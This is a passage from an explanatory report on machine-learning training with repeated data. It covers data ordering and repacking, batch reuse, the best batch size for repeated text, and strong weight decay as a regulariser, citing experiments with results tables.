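independent ones. Ten million documents covering ten million meanings, some of them repeated by chance, are worth about 9.1 million if ρ is 0.1 and five million if ρ is 1. The same collection thus becomes effectively smaller as the model improves.

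Larger collections also contain more near-matches than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million deduplicated web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. As the sample grew to about a million documents, this distance shrank along a predictable curve, but beyond ten million it shrank much faster. In text written by language models, this change came at a tenth of the size, so generated text may run out of variety sooner.

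The evidence that repeating the same meaning in different words harms training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues' models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise duplicates in meaning, so the researchers trained them on exact repeats, drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools barely affected the smallest models but sharply raised the loss of larger ones. However, the token budget grew with model size, so the largest model drew on the same pool about ten times as often as the smallest. This heavier repetition could explain much of the pattern even if all the models recognised meaning equally well. Kazdan and colleagues call exact copies a pessimistic stand-in for texts that share only their meaning.

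## Does it matter in what order the examples come back?

The laws for repeated data use only counts, such as the number of epochs and the amount of unique text. Two runs with identical counts can still end with different losses, because the loss also depends on when each example is repeated and which other examples share its batch. Reshuffling the data before every epoch gives a somewhat lower loss than keeping a fixed order. Repeating the same data several times in a row can leave a model worse than a single pass would.

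### Four schemes on six examples

Sampling with replacement draws each example at random from the whole dataset, regardless of earlier draws. A fixed order goes through the examples in the same sequence every epoch. Random reshuffling makes a new random order at the start of each epoch. Consecutive reuse takes several steps on one batch before moving to the next.

Suppose a dataset has six examples, numbered 1 to 6, and the batch size is two, so an epoch takes three steps. The table shows one possible run of six steps under each scheme, with bars separating the batches.

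| Scheme | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | 2, 5 / 5, 1 / 3, 2 | 6, 1 / 3, 3 / 5, 1 |
| Fixed order | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 |
| Random reshuffling | 3, 6 / 1, 4 / 5, 2 | 2, 3 / 6, 1 / 4, 5 |
| Consecutive reuse | 1, 2 / 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 3, 4 / 5, 6 / 5, 6 |

The last three schemes use every example exactly twice. Sampling with replacement uses three of the examples three times and never uses example 4. On a large dataset, it misses about 37% of the examples in the first epoch's worth of draws. The fixed order always puts examples 1 and 2 in the same batch, followed by the batch of 3 and 4. Reshuffling changes which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. With consecutive reuse, the network trains on example 1 twice in quick succession and then never again.

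### What the theory of reshuffling covers

Most training programs reshuffle the examples each epoch, but theorists long preferred to analyse sampling with replacement because its draws are independent. The network with a single weight shows why reshuffling should do better. Its four training draws were 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5, and each step moves w a tenth of the way towards the current draw. Suppose w has reached 0.5. An epoch that uses each draw once, in that order, pulls w up and down by nearly equal amounts and leaves it at 0.495. Sampling with replacement might pick 1.0 twice, then 0.8 and 0.4, which leaves w at 0.594. Such imbalances keep moving w away from the average. Taking smaller steps is the usual remedy, but it slows training.

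*How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Safran and Shamir, 2019) compares the schemes' optimisation error on bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum. This error is the amount by which the training loss still exceeds its minimum after k epochs over n examples with a constant step size. The rates below leave out constants, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

| Scheme | Worst-case error shrinks like | 1,000 examples, 10 epochs |
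|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | 1/(nk) | 10⁻⁴ |
| One order chosen in advance | 1/k² | 10⁻² |
| One random order, kept for all epochs | 1/(nk²) | 10⁻⁵ |
| Random reshuffling | 1/(nk)² + 1/(nk³) | 10⁻⁶ |

An order chosen in advance may be unlucky, and it then repeats the same error in every epoch. A single random shuffle removes most of that risk, and a new shuffle for each epoch does better. After one epoch, though, reshuffling converges at the same 1/n rate as sampling with replacement, so its advantage appears only over multiple epochs.

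It has been harder to establish how many epochs reshuffling needs before it beats sampling with replacement. HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, proved an error rate of 1/T² + n³/T³ for reshuffling after T steps, against 1/T for sampling with replacement. For k epochs over n examples, T = nk, so the reshuffling guarantee is better only once k exceeds roughly the square root of n, or 1,000 epochs for a million examples.

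Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed much of this restriction for smooth convex losses, a broader class in which every local minimum is a global one. Write d for the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, σ² for the variance of the examples' gradients at the minimum, and S for the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. Up to constants, the guarantees are

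$$\text{with replacement:}\quad \frac{d^2}{\eta nk} + \eta\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{reshuffling:}\quad \frac{d^2}{\eta nk} + \eta\sigma^2\min(1,\ \eta nS)$$

The first term is the distance still to travel, and the second is the error from noisy gradients. Reshuffling multiplies the noise term by ηnS when ηnS is below 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Earlier results, including one by Mishchenko and colleagues in 2020, had the same factor without the limit of 1, but held only for step sizes below about 1/(nS). With a million examples, that is a million times smaller than the largest step that sampling with replacement allows. Liu's version covers ordinary step sizes and shows that reshuffling is never worse than sampling with replacement, after any number of epochs.

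Reshuffling is strictly better, however, only with very small steps or when the number of epochs exceeds a threshold proportional to n. A language model trained for four epochs on a large dataset is probably far below that threshold. So even if its loss were convex, which it isn't, the theorem would guarantee only that reshuffling is no worse.

All of these results concern training loss. In the one-weight example, reshuffling brings w to 0.5 more reliably, but the true mean is still 0. The theory therefore can't show whether a better order improves a network's predictions on unseen examples.

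### Cutting the text differently in each epoch

For language models, what counts as the same example depends partly on how the training text is divided. The program joins documents end to end, cuts the result into fixed-length sequences, and has the model predict each token from the earlier tokens in its sequence. The cuts usually fall in the middle of documents.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) compared three ways of repeating one billion tokens of filtered web text when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first kept the sequences, the batches and their order the same in every epoch. The second kept the sequences but shuffled them into new batches. The third, which Min calls repacking, shuffled the documents and cut them into new sequences. Min tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method and batch size, and reported each run's lowest loss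 on 100 million held-out tokens and the epoch at which it occurred.

| Data in each epoch | Batch of 64 sequences | Batch of 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences, same batches | 3.011 (epoch 16) | 3.205 (epoch 8) |
| Same sequences, new batches | 2.977 (epoch 20) | 3.124 (epoch 8) |
| New sequences, new batches | 2.971 (epoch 24) | 3.064 (epoch 24) |

Repacking documents in a different order changes the context the model sees. Suppose a sequence holds eight tokens, and documents A, B and C have five, six and five. In the order A, B, C, the first sequence contains all of A and the first three tokens of B, and the second contains the rest of B and all of C. The model must predict B's fifth token from its fourth alone. If the next epoch uses the order C, A, B, the cut falls inside A and B stays whole, so the model predicts the same token from four earlier tokens of the document. The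 text is the same, but the prediction problem is new, and having memorised the old sequence helps less.

At a batch size of 64, shuffling sequences lowered the loss by 0.034 nats, and repacking lowered it by a further 0.006. The second gain is small but probably real, because the losses had a standard deviation of only 0.0008 when Min trained on three separately drawn billion-token collections with that batch size. At a batch size of 512, the gains were 0.081 and 0.060. Smaller batches gave lower losses throughout, probably because their noisier gradients already limit overfitting, which would leave less overfitting for a varied order to prevent.

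Repacking helped partly because the model kept improving for more epochs. With the larger batch, the fixed sequences gave their best result after eight epochs and the repacked ones after 24, so the better model also took three times the compute. A developer who can train for only a few epochs should expect a smaller gain from repacking than the table shows.

Developers may not know which method they use. Min surveyed nine open-source training programs and found that, by default, two keep the batches fixed, four shuffle sequences and three repack documents. The choice also affects how published results compare. Kim and colleagues, who studied training with unlimited compute, kept the same sequence order in every epoch, so their models may have started to overfit earlier than they would have with shuffled or repacked text.

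### Replaying a shard before moving on

Chai and Xiong tested a much more drastic change of order. They trained models with 59 to 511 million parameters on the same billion tokens of web text, split into files called shards. In the standard runs, the program went through all the shards once per epoch. In a second set, it reordered the shards each epoch. In a third, it trained on each shard R times in a row before opening the next. Model size, unique tokens and the number of epochs, R, were the same in all three.

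Reordering the shards changed the held-out loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. This is compatible with Min's finding that shuffling sequences gave a gain of 0.034 nats per token, which is only about 0.01 bits per byte. Reordering whole shards is also a coarser change than mixing their sequences into new batches.

Consecutive replay of each shard raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with ordinary spacing. Extra epochs with ordinary spacing lowered the loss of models in this size range by at most 0.10, so the worst consecutive run must have ended at least 0.35 above a single pass over the same text.

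The same runs show that the gap between training loss and held-out loss can be misleading. For the model with 511 million parameters and eight repeats, held-out loss was 0.10 bits per byte higher than training loss when the repeats were an epoch apart, but only 0.005 higher with consecutive replay. Such a small gap would usually be taken to mean that the model had hardly overfitted, yet its held-out loss was higher than that of the model trained with repeats an epoch apart. The model probably fits each shard closely while training on it, then forgets most of what was particular to that shard during the many steps on later ones, so that by the end it predicts the early shards about as badly as text it has never seen.

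### Repeating a batch while the next one loads

Consecutive reuse nevertheless has a practical appeal, because preparing a batch can take longer than training on it. For photographs, a program has to read each file, decompress it, crop it and change its colours before the accelerator (the chip that does the training arithmetic) can start. Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, proposed filling the wait with extra steps on data already loaded. If loading a batch takes t_load seconds, one step takes t_step, and the program takes e steps per batch loaded, then each batch occupies

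$$\max\{t_{\text{load}},\ e\times t_{\text{step}}\}$$

seconds. Extra steps cost no time as long as e stays below the ratio of the two times.

In their main demonstration, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures streamed from cloud storage, and loading the pictures took about six times as long as training on them. Using each loaded picture five times let the network reach 75% accuracy 3.25 times as fast as using it once. If the repeats had been as good as new pictures, training would have been five times as fast, so the network needed about one and a half times as many steps as it would have with new pictures. This was milder than replaying identical pictures, because the program repeated each picture before randomly cropping it and changing its colours.

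Choi and colleagues count every picture read from disk as fresh, even if the network trained on it in an earlier epoch. Their measurements therefore compare immediate repeats with a mix of new data and spaced repeats. However, one of their runs used a Common Crawl text collection so large that training never finished one epoch, so every example read from disk was new. Reuse reduced the amount of data needed in that run too.

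Where the program inserts the repeats affects how useful they are. Choi and colleagues tested three places on five tasks in language, image classification and object detection, using each example twice. Repeating examples before the random alterations needed the least newly loaded data, repeating them after the alterations needed more, and repeating whole batches needed the most. Repeating batches still beat ordinary training on every task except ImageNet classification, where it made no difference. A larger shuffle buffer, which holds examples in memory so that the copies arrive further apart, improved all three methods. These results agree with the shard experiment, since repeats become more useful as they become more varied and more widely spaced.

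The best number of uses depended on batch size. With batches of 1,024 examples, a language model needed the least newly loaded data to reach the target loss at somewhere between four and eight uses. It needed more at sixteen uses, though still much less than with ordinary training. With batches of 4,096, sixteen uses were still better than eight.

Choi and colleagues found no case in which using each example a reasonable number of times kept a network from reaching its target. They also compared ordinary training with training that loaded the same amount of data but used each example four times. The best results with repeats were at least as good for both the language model and the ResNet-50. However, the runs with repeats took four times as many steps, so they show that extra steps on loaded data are better than idle time. Choi and colleagues don't expect repeats to beat new data for the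 same number of steps.

### Four steps in a row against four epochs

A year earlier, in *Faster SGD training by minibatch persistency*, Fischetti, Mandatelli and Salvagnin (2018) had proposed reusing a whole batch. They reasoned that a large batch is a fair sample of the whole dataset, so a network can overfit it slightly without much harm. They trained a reduced version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and took one, two or five consecutive steps on each batch.

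With batches of 32 images, taking five steps per batch gave a best accuracy of 64.5% after 30 epochs, while taking one step gave 63.6% after 80 epochs. Both took about 600 seconds, so the five-step method saved data but not time. Its test loss also began to rise much earlier. With batches of 512, five steps gave the best accuracy and the lowest test loss.

Choi and colleagues objected, with good reason, that the comparison had no properly tuned baseline. Fischetti and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, and their networks reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below what even modest networks achieve. Several small steps on one batch have roughly the same effect as one larger step, so if the learning rate was too low for large batches, taking five steps on each batch may have helped only by compensating for that.

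In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, Fischetti (2026) reran the test with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. The experiments used a 49-million-parameter language model trained on educational web text, with eight random seeds for every comparison. In the most direct test, two runs trained on the same 25 million tokens for the same number of steps. One took four consecutive steps on each batch in a single pass, and the other made four ordinary epochs. The table also gives the loss for runs of the same length trained on text that never repeated.

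| Sequences per batch | Steps | Four steps in a row | Four spaced epochs | New text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,048 | 4.77 | 4.22 | 4.21 |
| 128 | 760 | 4.89 | 4.71 | 4.67 |
| 512 | 188 | 5.85 | 5.87 | 5.85 |

With batches of 32 and 128, spaced epochs did better than consecutive steps with every seed. Spaced epochs came close to the runs on new text, while consecutive steps lost 0.55 nats with batches of 32 and 0.18 with batches of 128. With batches of 512, the two methods were indistinguishable. Consecutive steps did better by 0.02 nats on average, with a 95% interval from 0.06 better to 0.02 worse.

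Averaging probably explains the dependence on batch size. A gradient from 32 sequences contains a lot of noise specific to those sequences, and four steps in a row on the same batch add that noise four times, as duplicated rows do in a regression. A gradient from 512 sequences is closer to the gradient of the whole dataset, so following it four times does less harm. Fischetti treats this explanation as a conjecture because the experiment did not measure gradient noise.

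The result at 512 also comes from the very start of training. A loss of 5.85 nats means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 350, and 188 steps are too few to get much further. According to Fischetti, *Stochastic Optimization with Laggard Data Pipelines* (2020) proves that extra steps on a loaded batch speed up the early phase of training but leave the error from a limited sample unchanged. That would fit a tie while every run was still in the early phase, and the tie may not last in longer runs.

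A second set of experiments measured how many steps and how much new text each method needed to reach a chosen loss, compared with using every batch once. With batches of 32, taking four steps in a row on each batch required 5.6 times as many steps and 1.4 times as much text. With batches of 128, it required 1.4 times as many steps but only 36% of the text. With batches of 512, it appeared to be better on both measures, requiring 88% of the steps and 22% of the text.

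Part of that last result came from the learning-rate schedule. The reuse runs had four times as many planned steps, so their learning rate was still near its peak when they reached the target, whereas the ordinary runs' had fallen by at least half. When Fischetti put both methods on the same schedule, reuse took 1.04 times as many steps as ordinary training, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.09. Four-fold reuse still saved text, since it needed about a quarter as much new data for the same number of steps.

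Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to get a new batch. In Fischetti's runs, the text was already tokenised and loaded so quickly that a repeated step was no faster than a new one. Consecutive reuse is better suited to images streamed over a slow network, examples that a simulator has to generate, or a data stream that the program can't rewind. If the program can read the data again later, it can use spaced epochs instead, which did at least as well at every batch size Fischetti tried.

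## Does the best batch size change when data are reused?

When Fischetti took several steps in a row on the same batch, the harm was greatest for small batches, probably because their gradients are noisier. When repeats are spaced across ordinary epochs, the same noise may help. Min found that language models trained repeatedly on the same text did best with batches several times smaller than the usual single-pass rules recommend. The study covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and its result agrees with older experiments on images.

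### What gradient noise is

A minibatch gives an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and the error in that estimate is gradient noise. In the single-weight network, this noise shrinks as batches grow. At w = 0.5, the gradient over all four draws is exactly zero, so any nonzero minibatch gradient is noise. That gradient can be as large as 1.4 for a single draw but is at most 0.8 for a batch of two.

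For batches much smaller than the dataset, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, derive the variance that noise adds to one step:

$$\text{variance of one step} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C$$

Here C describes how much the gradients of single examples vary. Halving the batch size doubles the variance of the noise in each step, and doubling the step size quadruples it. But doubling the step size also halves the number of steps needed to travel the same distance, so the variance accumulated over that distance only doubles. The total therefore depends on the ratio η/B, which Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the temperature.

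Developers who enlarge the batch often raise the step size to keep the ratio between the two constant. They can't do this indefinitely, because too large a step overshoots the minimum and training diverges. When Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier for 200 epochs with plain SGD, the best step size grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 images, then stopped growing. With larger batches, training had less noise and test accuracy fell.

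### The argument over large batches

Large batches let many chips share the work of each training step, but Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) reported in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that large batches make networks generalise worse. They trained six small networks on images or speech until the training loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly with both batch sizes, but the large batches gave lower test accuracy on every network, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

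Keskar and colleagues found that small changes to the final weights raised the training loss roughly 10 to 200 times as much after large-batch training as after small-batch training. They proposed that noise in small-batch training pushes the weights out of such sharp minima and into flatter ones, where the network's performance depends less on the weights' exact values. Sharpness is an uncertain guide to generalisation, though, because, as Hoffer and colleagues note, rescaling a network's weights can increase sharpness without limit and leave the loss unchanged.

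Hoffer and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy of large-batch training to too few steps. A run with batches of 4,096 pictures takes 32 times fewer steps per epoch than one with batches of 128. For a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, the larger batch reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1% over the same number of epochs. A larger step size raised it to 89.3%. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, and computing those averages over groups of 128 raised accuracy further, to 90.5%. Training for as many steps as the small-batch run then raised it to 93.1%. This took 32 times as many epochs, so the network reused each picture far more without losing accuracy.

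A much larger study by Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, pointed the same way. They trained 168,160 models, tuning the step size separately for every batch size, and found no evidence that large batches necessarily give worse results. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and compute budgets. One of their cases does suggest that noise can help. With batches above 16,384 images, a ResNet-50 could not reach 25% error on ImageNet within the budget until they added label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no effect at small ones.

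Smith and colleagues compared batch sizes using the same number of steps and a step size tuned for each batch size, which the earlier studies had not done. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps.

| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5% | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
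| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

The two largest batch sizes fitted the training pictures better than a batch of 2,048, but they classified new pictures worse. Larger batches go through more epochs in the same number of steps, so excessive repetition might have caused the drop. Smith and colleagues tested this by training with the batch of 16,384 for fewer steps, and accuracy did not improve. Noise therefore seems to help, but on this task accuracy fell sharply only when each batch held about a third of the dataset.

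### Fresh data and reused data

The image experiments all reused their images many times, which may be why gradient noise helped. In a single pass, a larger batch brings the gradient closer to the population gradient. On reused data, it brings the gradient closer to that of the training set, and following that gradient exactly eventually fits the model to patterns that appear in the set only by chance.

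Noise does not help every model that reuses data. In the one-weight network, it only makes w fluctuate around 0.5, which adds to the average error. If noise helps real networks, this is probably because many settings of the weights fit the training set, and noise affects which of them the network reaches.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, either on fresh C4 text or repeatedly on about 100 million tokens of it. On the repeated text, large batches lowered the held-out loss faster at first but then stalled at a higher loss than small batches. On fresh text, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m and ImageNet showed the same contrast.

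In a second experiment, Vyas and colleagues tested whether noise leads a model to a different solution when data are fresh. Partway through a run, they raised the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a model trained at 512 from the start. Soon after the switch, the two models' predictions also differed no more than those of two separate runs at 512. In a single pass, noise seems to slow training without changing the solution the model is moving towards.

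This is good evidence about small models. Vyas and colleagues averaged at least four runs per setting and found the same pattern on three datasets. But they approximated a single pass over ImageNet with ten epochs of randomly altered images. They also used the same step size for every batch size, so poor tuning may explain part of the large batches' disadvantage on reused data.

Their comparison holds the number of steps fixed, so larger batches see more data. When they held the number of examples fixed instead, larger batches did worse on CIFAR-5m whether or not the images repeated. A developer with a fixed amount of fresh text may therefore still prefer small batches, because they allow more steps.

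*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends the smallest batch that fully uses the hardware. Early in training the gradient is large compared with its noise, so averaging over more examples adds computation but little accuracy. Close to a minimum the gradient shrinks while the noise may not, and larger batches become more useful. Repeated training gets closer to a minimum of the training loss than a single pass does, so by this argument larger batches would suit reused data. If small batches do better on reused data, it is probably because they generalise better.

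### The best batch size for a billion repeated tokens

Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs, step size and weight decay for repeated training, but they chose a batch size from a single-pass test and kept it fixed. In October 2026, Min tuned batch size along with the other three. Min's models trained on the same billion tokens as in the repacking experiment, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the best held-out loss, in nats per token, for each batch size and the number of epochs that produced it.

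| Sequences per batch | 153 million parameters | 474 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not run | not run | 3.017 (20 epochs) |
| 32 | 3.350 (88) | 3.113 (32) | 3.001 (20) |
| 64 | 3.332 (112) | 3.093 (32) | 2.977 (20) |
| 128 | 3.341 (72) | 3.101 (40) | 2.998 (16) |
| 256 | 3.360 (48) | 3.102 (32) | 3.037 (12) |
| 512 | 3.416 (40) | 3.136 (24) | 3.124 (8) |

All three curves are U-shaped, with the lowest loss at 64 sequences. For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.147 nats and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. The 474-million-parameter model was much less sensitive to batch size, with losses at 64, 128 and 256 within 0.01 of one another. A batch size of 64 was also best for the largest model on each of the three collections Min used to check the results.

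The tuned run matched a single pass over about eight billion fresh tokens with the same batch size, so the value of a repeated token, v, was about 0.37 over 20 epochs. Batch size also affects how well the common advice holds that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. Min found that with large batches, repeated and fresh text stay close for more epochs but fewer steps.

Min also measured performance on eight standard tests of common sense and science knowledge. The results were noisier than the held-out loss, but very large batches did poorly on these tests too.

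### Why the loss rises on both sides

Held-out losses during training help explain the shape of the curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Min chose the step size and weight decay separately for each entry.

| Epochs | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.420 | 3.397 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3.260 | 3.230 | 3.469 |
| 4 | 3.147 | 3.108 | 3.224 |
| 8 | 3.066 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
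| 12 | 3.034 | 2.996 | 3.198 |
| 20 | 3.017 | 2.977 | not run |

With a batch size of 512, the model initially does worse because it takes too few steps. One epoch has only 477 steps, compared with 3,815 at a batch size of 64, and the loss after that epoch is 0.6 higher. Later, the training loss at 512 falls below the training loss at 64, so a lack of steps can no longer be the problem. But the held-out loss stays higher than at 64 and begins to rise after eight epochs because the model is overfitting.

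Lower noise is a plausible cause. Between batches of 16 and 512, the best step size rose only fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002, so the ratio of step size to batch size (η/B) fell to an eighth. This ratio is only a rough guide to the noise here, because it applies to plain SGD and Min used AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight. Min thinks noise likely played a role but did not measure it directly.

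It is harder to explain by noise alone why a batch of 16 did worse than a batch of 64, because the smaller batch has noisier gradients. Min attributes the difference to the smaller batch taking four times as many steps per epoch. In later epochs, it reached a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss, so the extra steps went into fitting the training text. This is probably only part of the answer, because the batch of 16 was already 0.023 behind after the first epoch, before any text had repeated, and it finished 0.040 behind. More than half of the final gap therefore appeared before reuse could have caused it, and noisy gradients that slowed learning may account for that part.

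Two other results suggest that small batches act as a regulariser. When Min added other regularisers, including tied embeddings with weight decay and repacking of documents, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128. The best batch size also grew with the amount of unique text, and a fitted rule estimates that it grows by about 28% each time the text doubles and shrinks by about 9% each time the model size doubles. The rule is based on only 12 measurements and is typically off by 29% on them, but growth with more text makes sense because a model trained on more text needs less protection against overfitting.

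### Comparison with single-pass rules

Min compared the best batch size for the largest model with two published formulas for single-pass training, which predict the batch size from the total compute. Twenty epochs used about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, for which the formulas predict batches of about 1.23 million and 0.75 million tokens, or roughly 300 and 180 sequences. The measured best was 64 sequences, or 0.26 million tokens, so the predicted batches were 4.7 and 2.9 times as large. Public models of similar size typically used 512 to 2,048 sequences.

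These ratios probably overstate the effect of reuse. Other research groups fitted the formulas to their own models and training recipes, so recipe differences may account for part of the gap. Min's runs on fresh text also favoured small batches. Reaching the same loss took about eight billion tokens with a batch of 64 and about 16 billion with a batch of 1,024. Min's results therefore firmly support small batches for repeated text, but they don't show how much of their advantage comes from repetition. A cleaner test would tune the batch size in the same way for a single pass over 20 billion fresh tokens.

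### Steps, chips and deadlines

Training with small batches is harder to speed up with more chips, because the steps of a run must happen one after another. A developer can add chips to process a larger batch in about the same time, but can't use them to start the next step before the current one finishes. The best run with a batch size of 64 took about 76,000 steps, and the best run with 512 took 3,800.

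Researchers therefore ask how much a larger batch reduces the number of steps. Shallue and colleagues found the same pattern in every task they tried. At first, doubling the batch halves the steps needed to reach a given error. The reduction then gets smaller, and eventually larger batches don't reduce the steps at all. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses the amount of noise in the gradient to predict roughly the batch size at which this happens. That batch size ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to over ten million for the most extreme task.

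On repeated data, training with a larger batch can take fewer steps but produce a worse model. If the run with 512 sequences has eight times as many chips and stops at its best epoch, the losses in the table above show which batch size is better at each deadline.

| Steps before the deadline | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 3.397 | 3.124 |
| 7,600 | 3.230 | 3.124 |
| 15,300 | 3.108 | 3.124 |
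| 30,500 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
| 76,300 | 2.977 | 3.124 |

The larger batch is far better at short deadlines, but by about 15,000 steps the smaller one does better with an eighth of the chips. In Min's full comparison, which includes the batch sizes in between, the best batch size fell steadily as the deadline got longer. With time for 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss, but with time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 chips was better. A developer who uses every available chip to enlarge the batch may therefore end up with a worse model.

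Extra chips can also speed up each step without changing the batch, by giving each chip fewer sequences or only part of the model. Min estimated from a simulation that using eight times as many chips this way would make training the 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7 times faster.

Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion unique tokens. The fitted curves put the best run at 214 epochs with a batch of about 1,536 sequences, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 Nvidia H100 chips. The extrapolation is only illustrative, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest collection had three billion tokens, over 3,000 times less text. The fitted number of epochs grows as the amount of unique text to the power 0.51, and a power of 0.41 would cut the 214 epochs to about 85.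 Stopping early would make little difference to the loss, because the last eight of the 20 epochs in the measured run lowered it by only 0.019.

If small batches help because of their noise, adding noise to large batches should give the same benefit in fewer steps. Mori and Ueda (2020) report in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* that large batches with added noise generalised even better than small batches on real datasets. Shallue and colleagues had added random noise to the gradients of a ResNet-50, but this did not control overfitting. When Min tried adding noise with language models, it caused repeated spikes in the gradient.

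The most promising alternative in Min's tests was DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model on their own smaller batches and combine the results every 32 steps. Compared with ordinary large-batch runs of the same number of steps, DiLoCo gave a lower held-out loss in only one of four cases, but in all four it raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage.

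## Can regularisation make many passes safe?

The noise in small batches seems to limit overfitting as a side effect. Developers can also limit it deliberately with a regulariser, which is any change to training that makes it harder for a network to fit chance details in its examples. Researchers have tested weight decay more thoroughly than any other regulariser for repeated text. Set far above its usual strength, it removes most of the harm of repetition in models of up to about a billion parameters, but a repeated token still helps less than a new one.

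### Weight decay at thirty times the usual strength

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, before the optimiser's update u moves it:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,u$$

Here λ is the strength of the decay, which most language-model recipes set to about 0.1. At that value and a step size of 0.001, a weight that receives no gradient updates loses half its value in about 6,900 steps. At a λ of 3.2, it does so in about 220 steps. Stronger decay may help with repeated text because updates keep reinforcing a pattern that many documents share, while a detail found in only one document is reinforced once per epoch and fades in between.

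Kim and colleagues trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of filtered web text, with no limit on compute. Their baseline kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. It overfitted whether they added epochs or parameters. With more epochs, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first and then rose. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The baseline's best loss was 3.75.

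They then tuned weight decay along with the other two settings, adjusting each until no single change gave a better model.

| Model size (parameters) | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, loss fell every time the model grew, and it followed

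$$L \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling of model size roughly halves the distance to 3.43. The limit itself is an extrapolation from four model sizes, though it moved by at most 0.02 when the researchers used other random seeds. Without extrapolating, the baseline would have needed about 2.1 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which had seven parameters for every unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

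This changes how to read the earlier finding that large models tolerate less repetition when the text is fixed. Strong weight decay stopped the extra parameters from doing harm, but the best number of epochs still fell from 16 to 8 as the models grew.

### When strong decay is worth its cost

Strong weight decay makes a model worse if it sees its text only once. Lovelace and colleagues trained the same grid of models with weight decay λ at 0.1 and at 1.0, changing nothing else. The stronger setting cut P, the constant for the harm from repetition in their penalty law, by about 70%. But in single-epoch training it gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

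Strong decay therefore helps only when a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. Their law puts the threshold at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 250 million unique tokens and about 10¹⁹ for 500 million. They tested this by training the model that the law predicts is best for each setting. Each entry below gives the model size, number of epochs and resulting perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
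|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million, 6 epochs: 23.4 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 22.9 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 21.7 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 epochs: 23.1 | 1 billion, 6 epochs: 20.3 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 | 830 million, 4 epochs: 18.8 |
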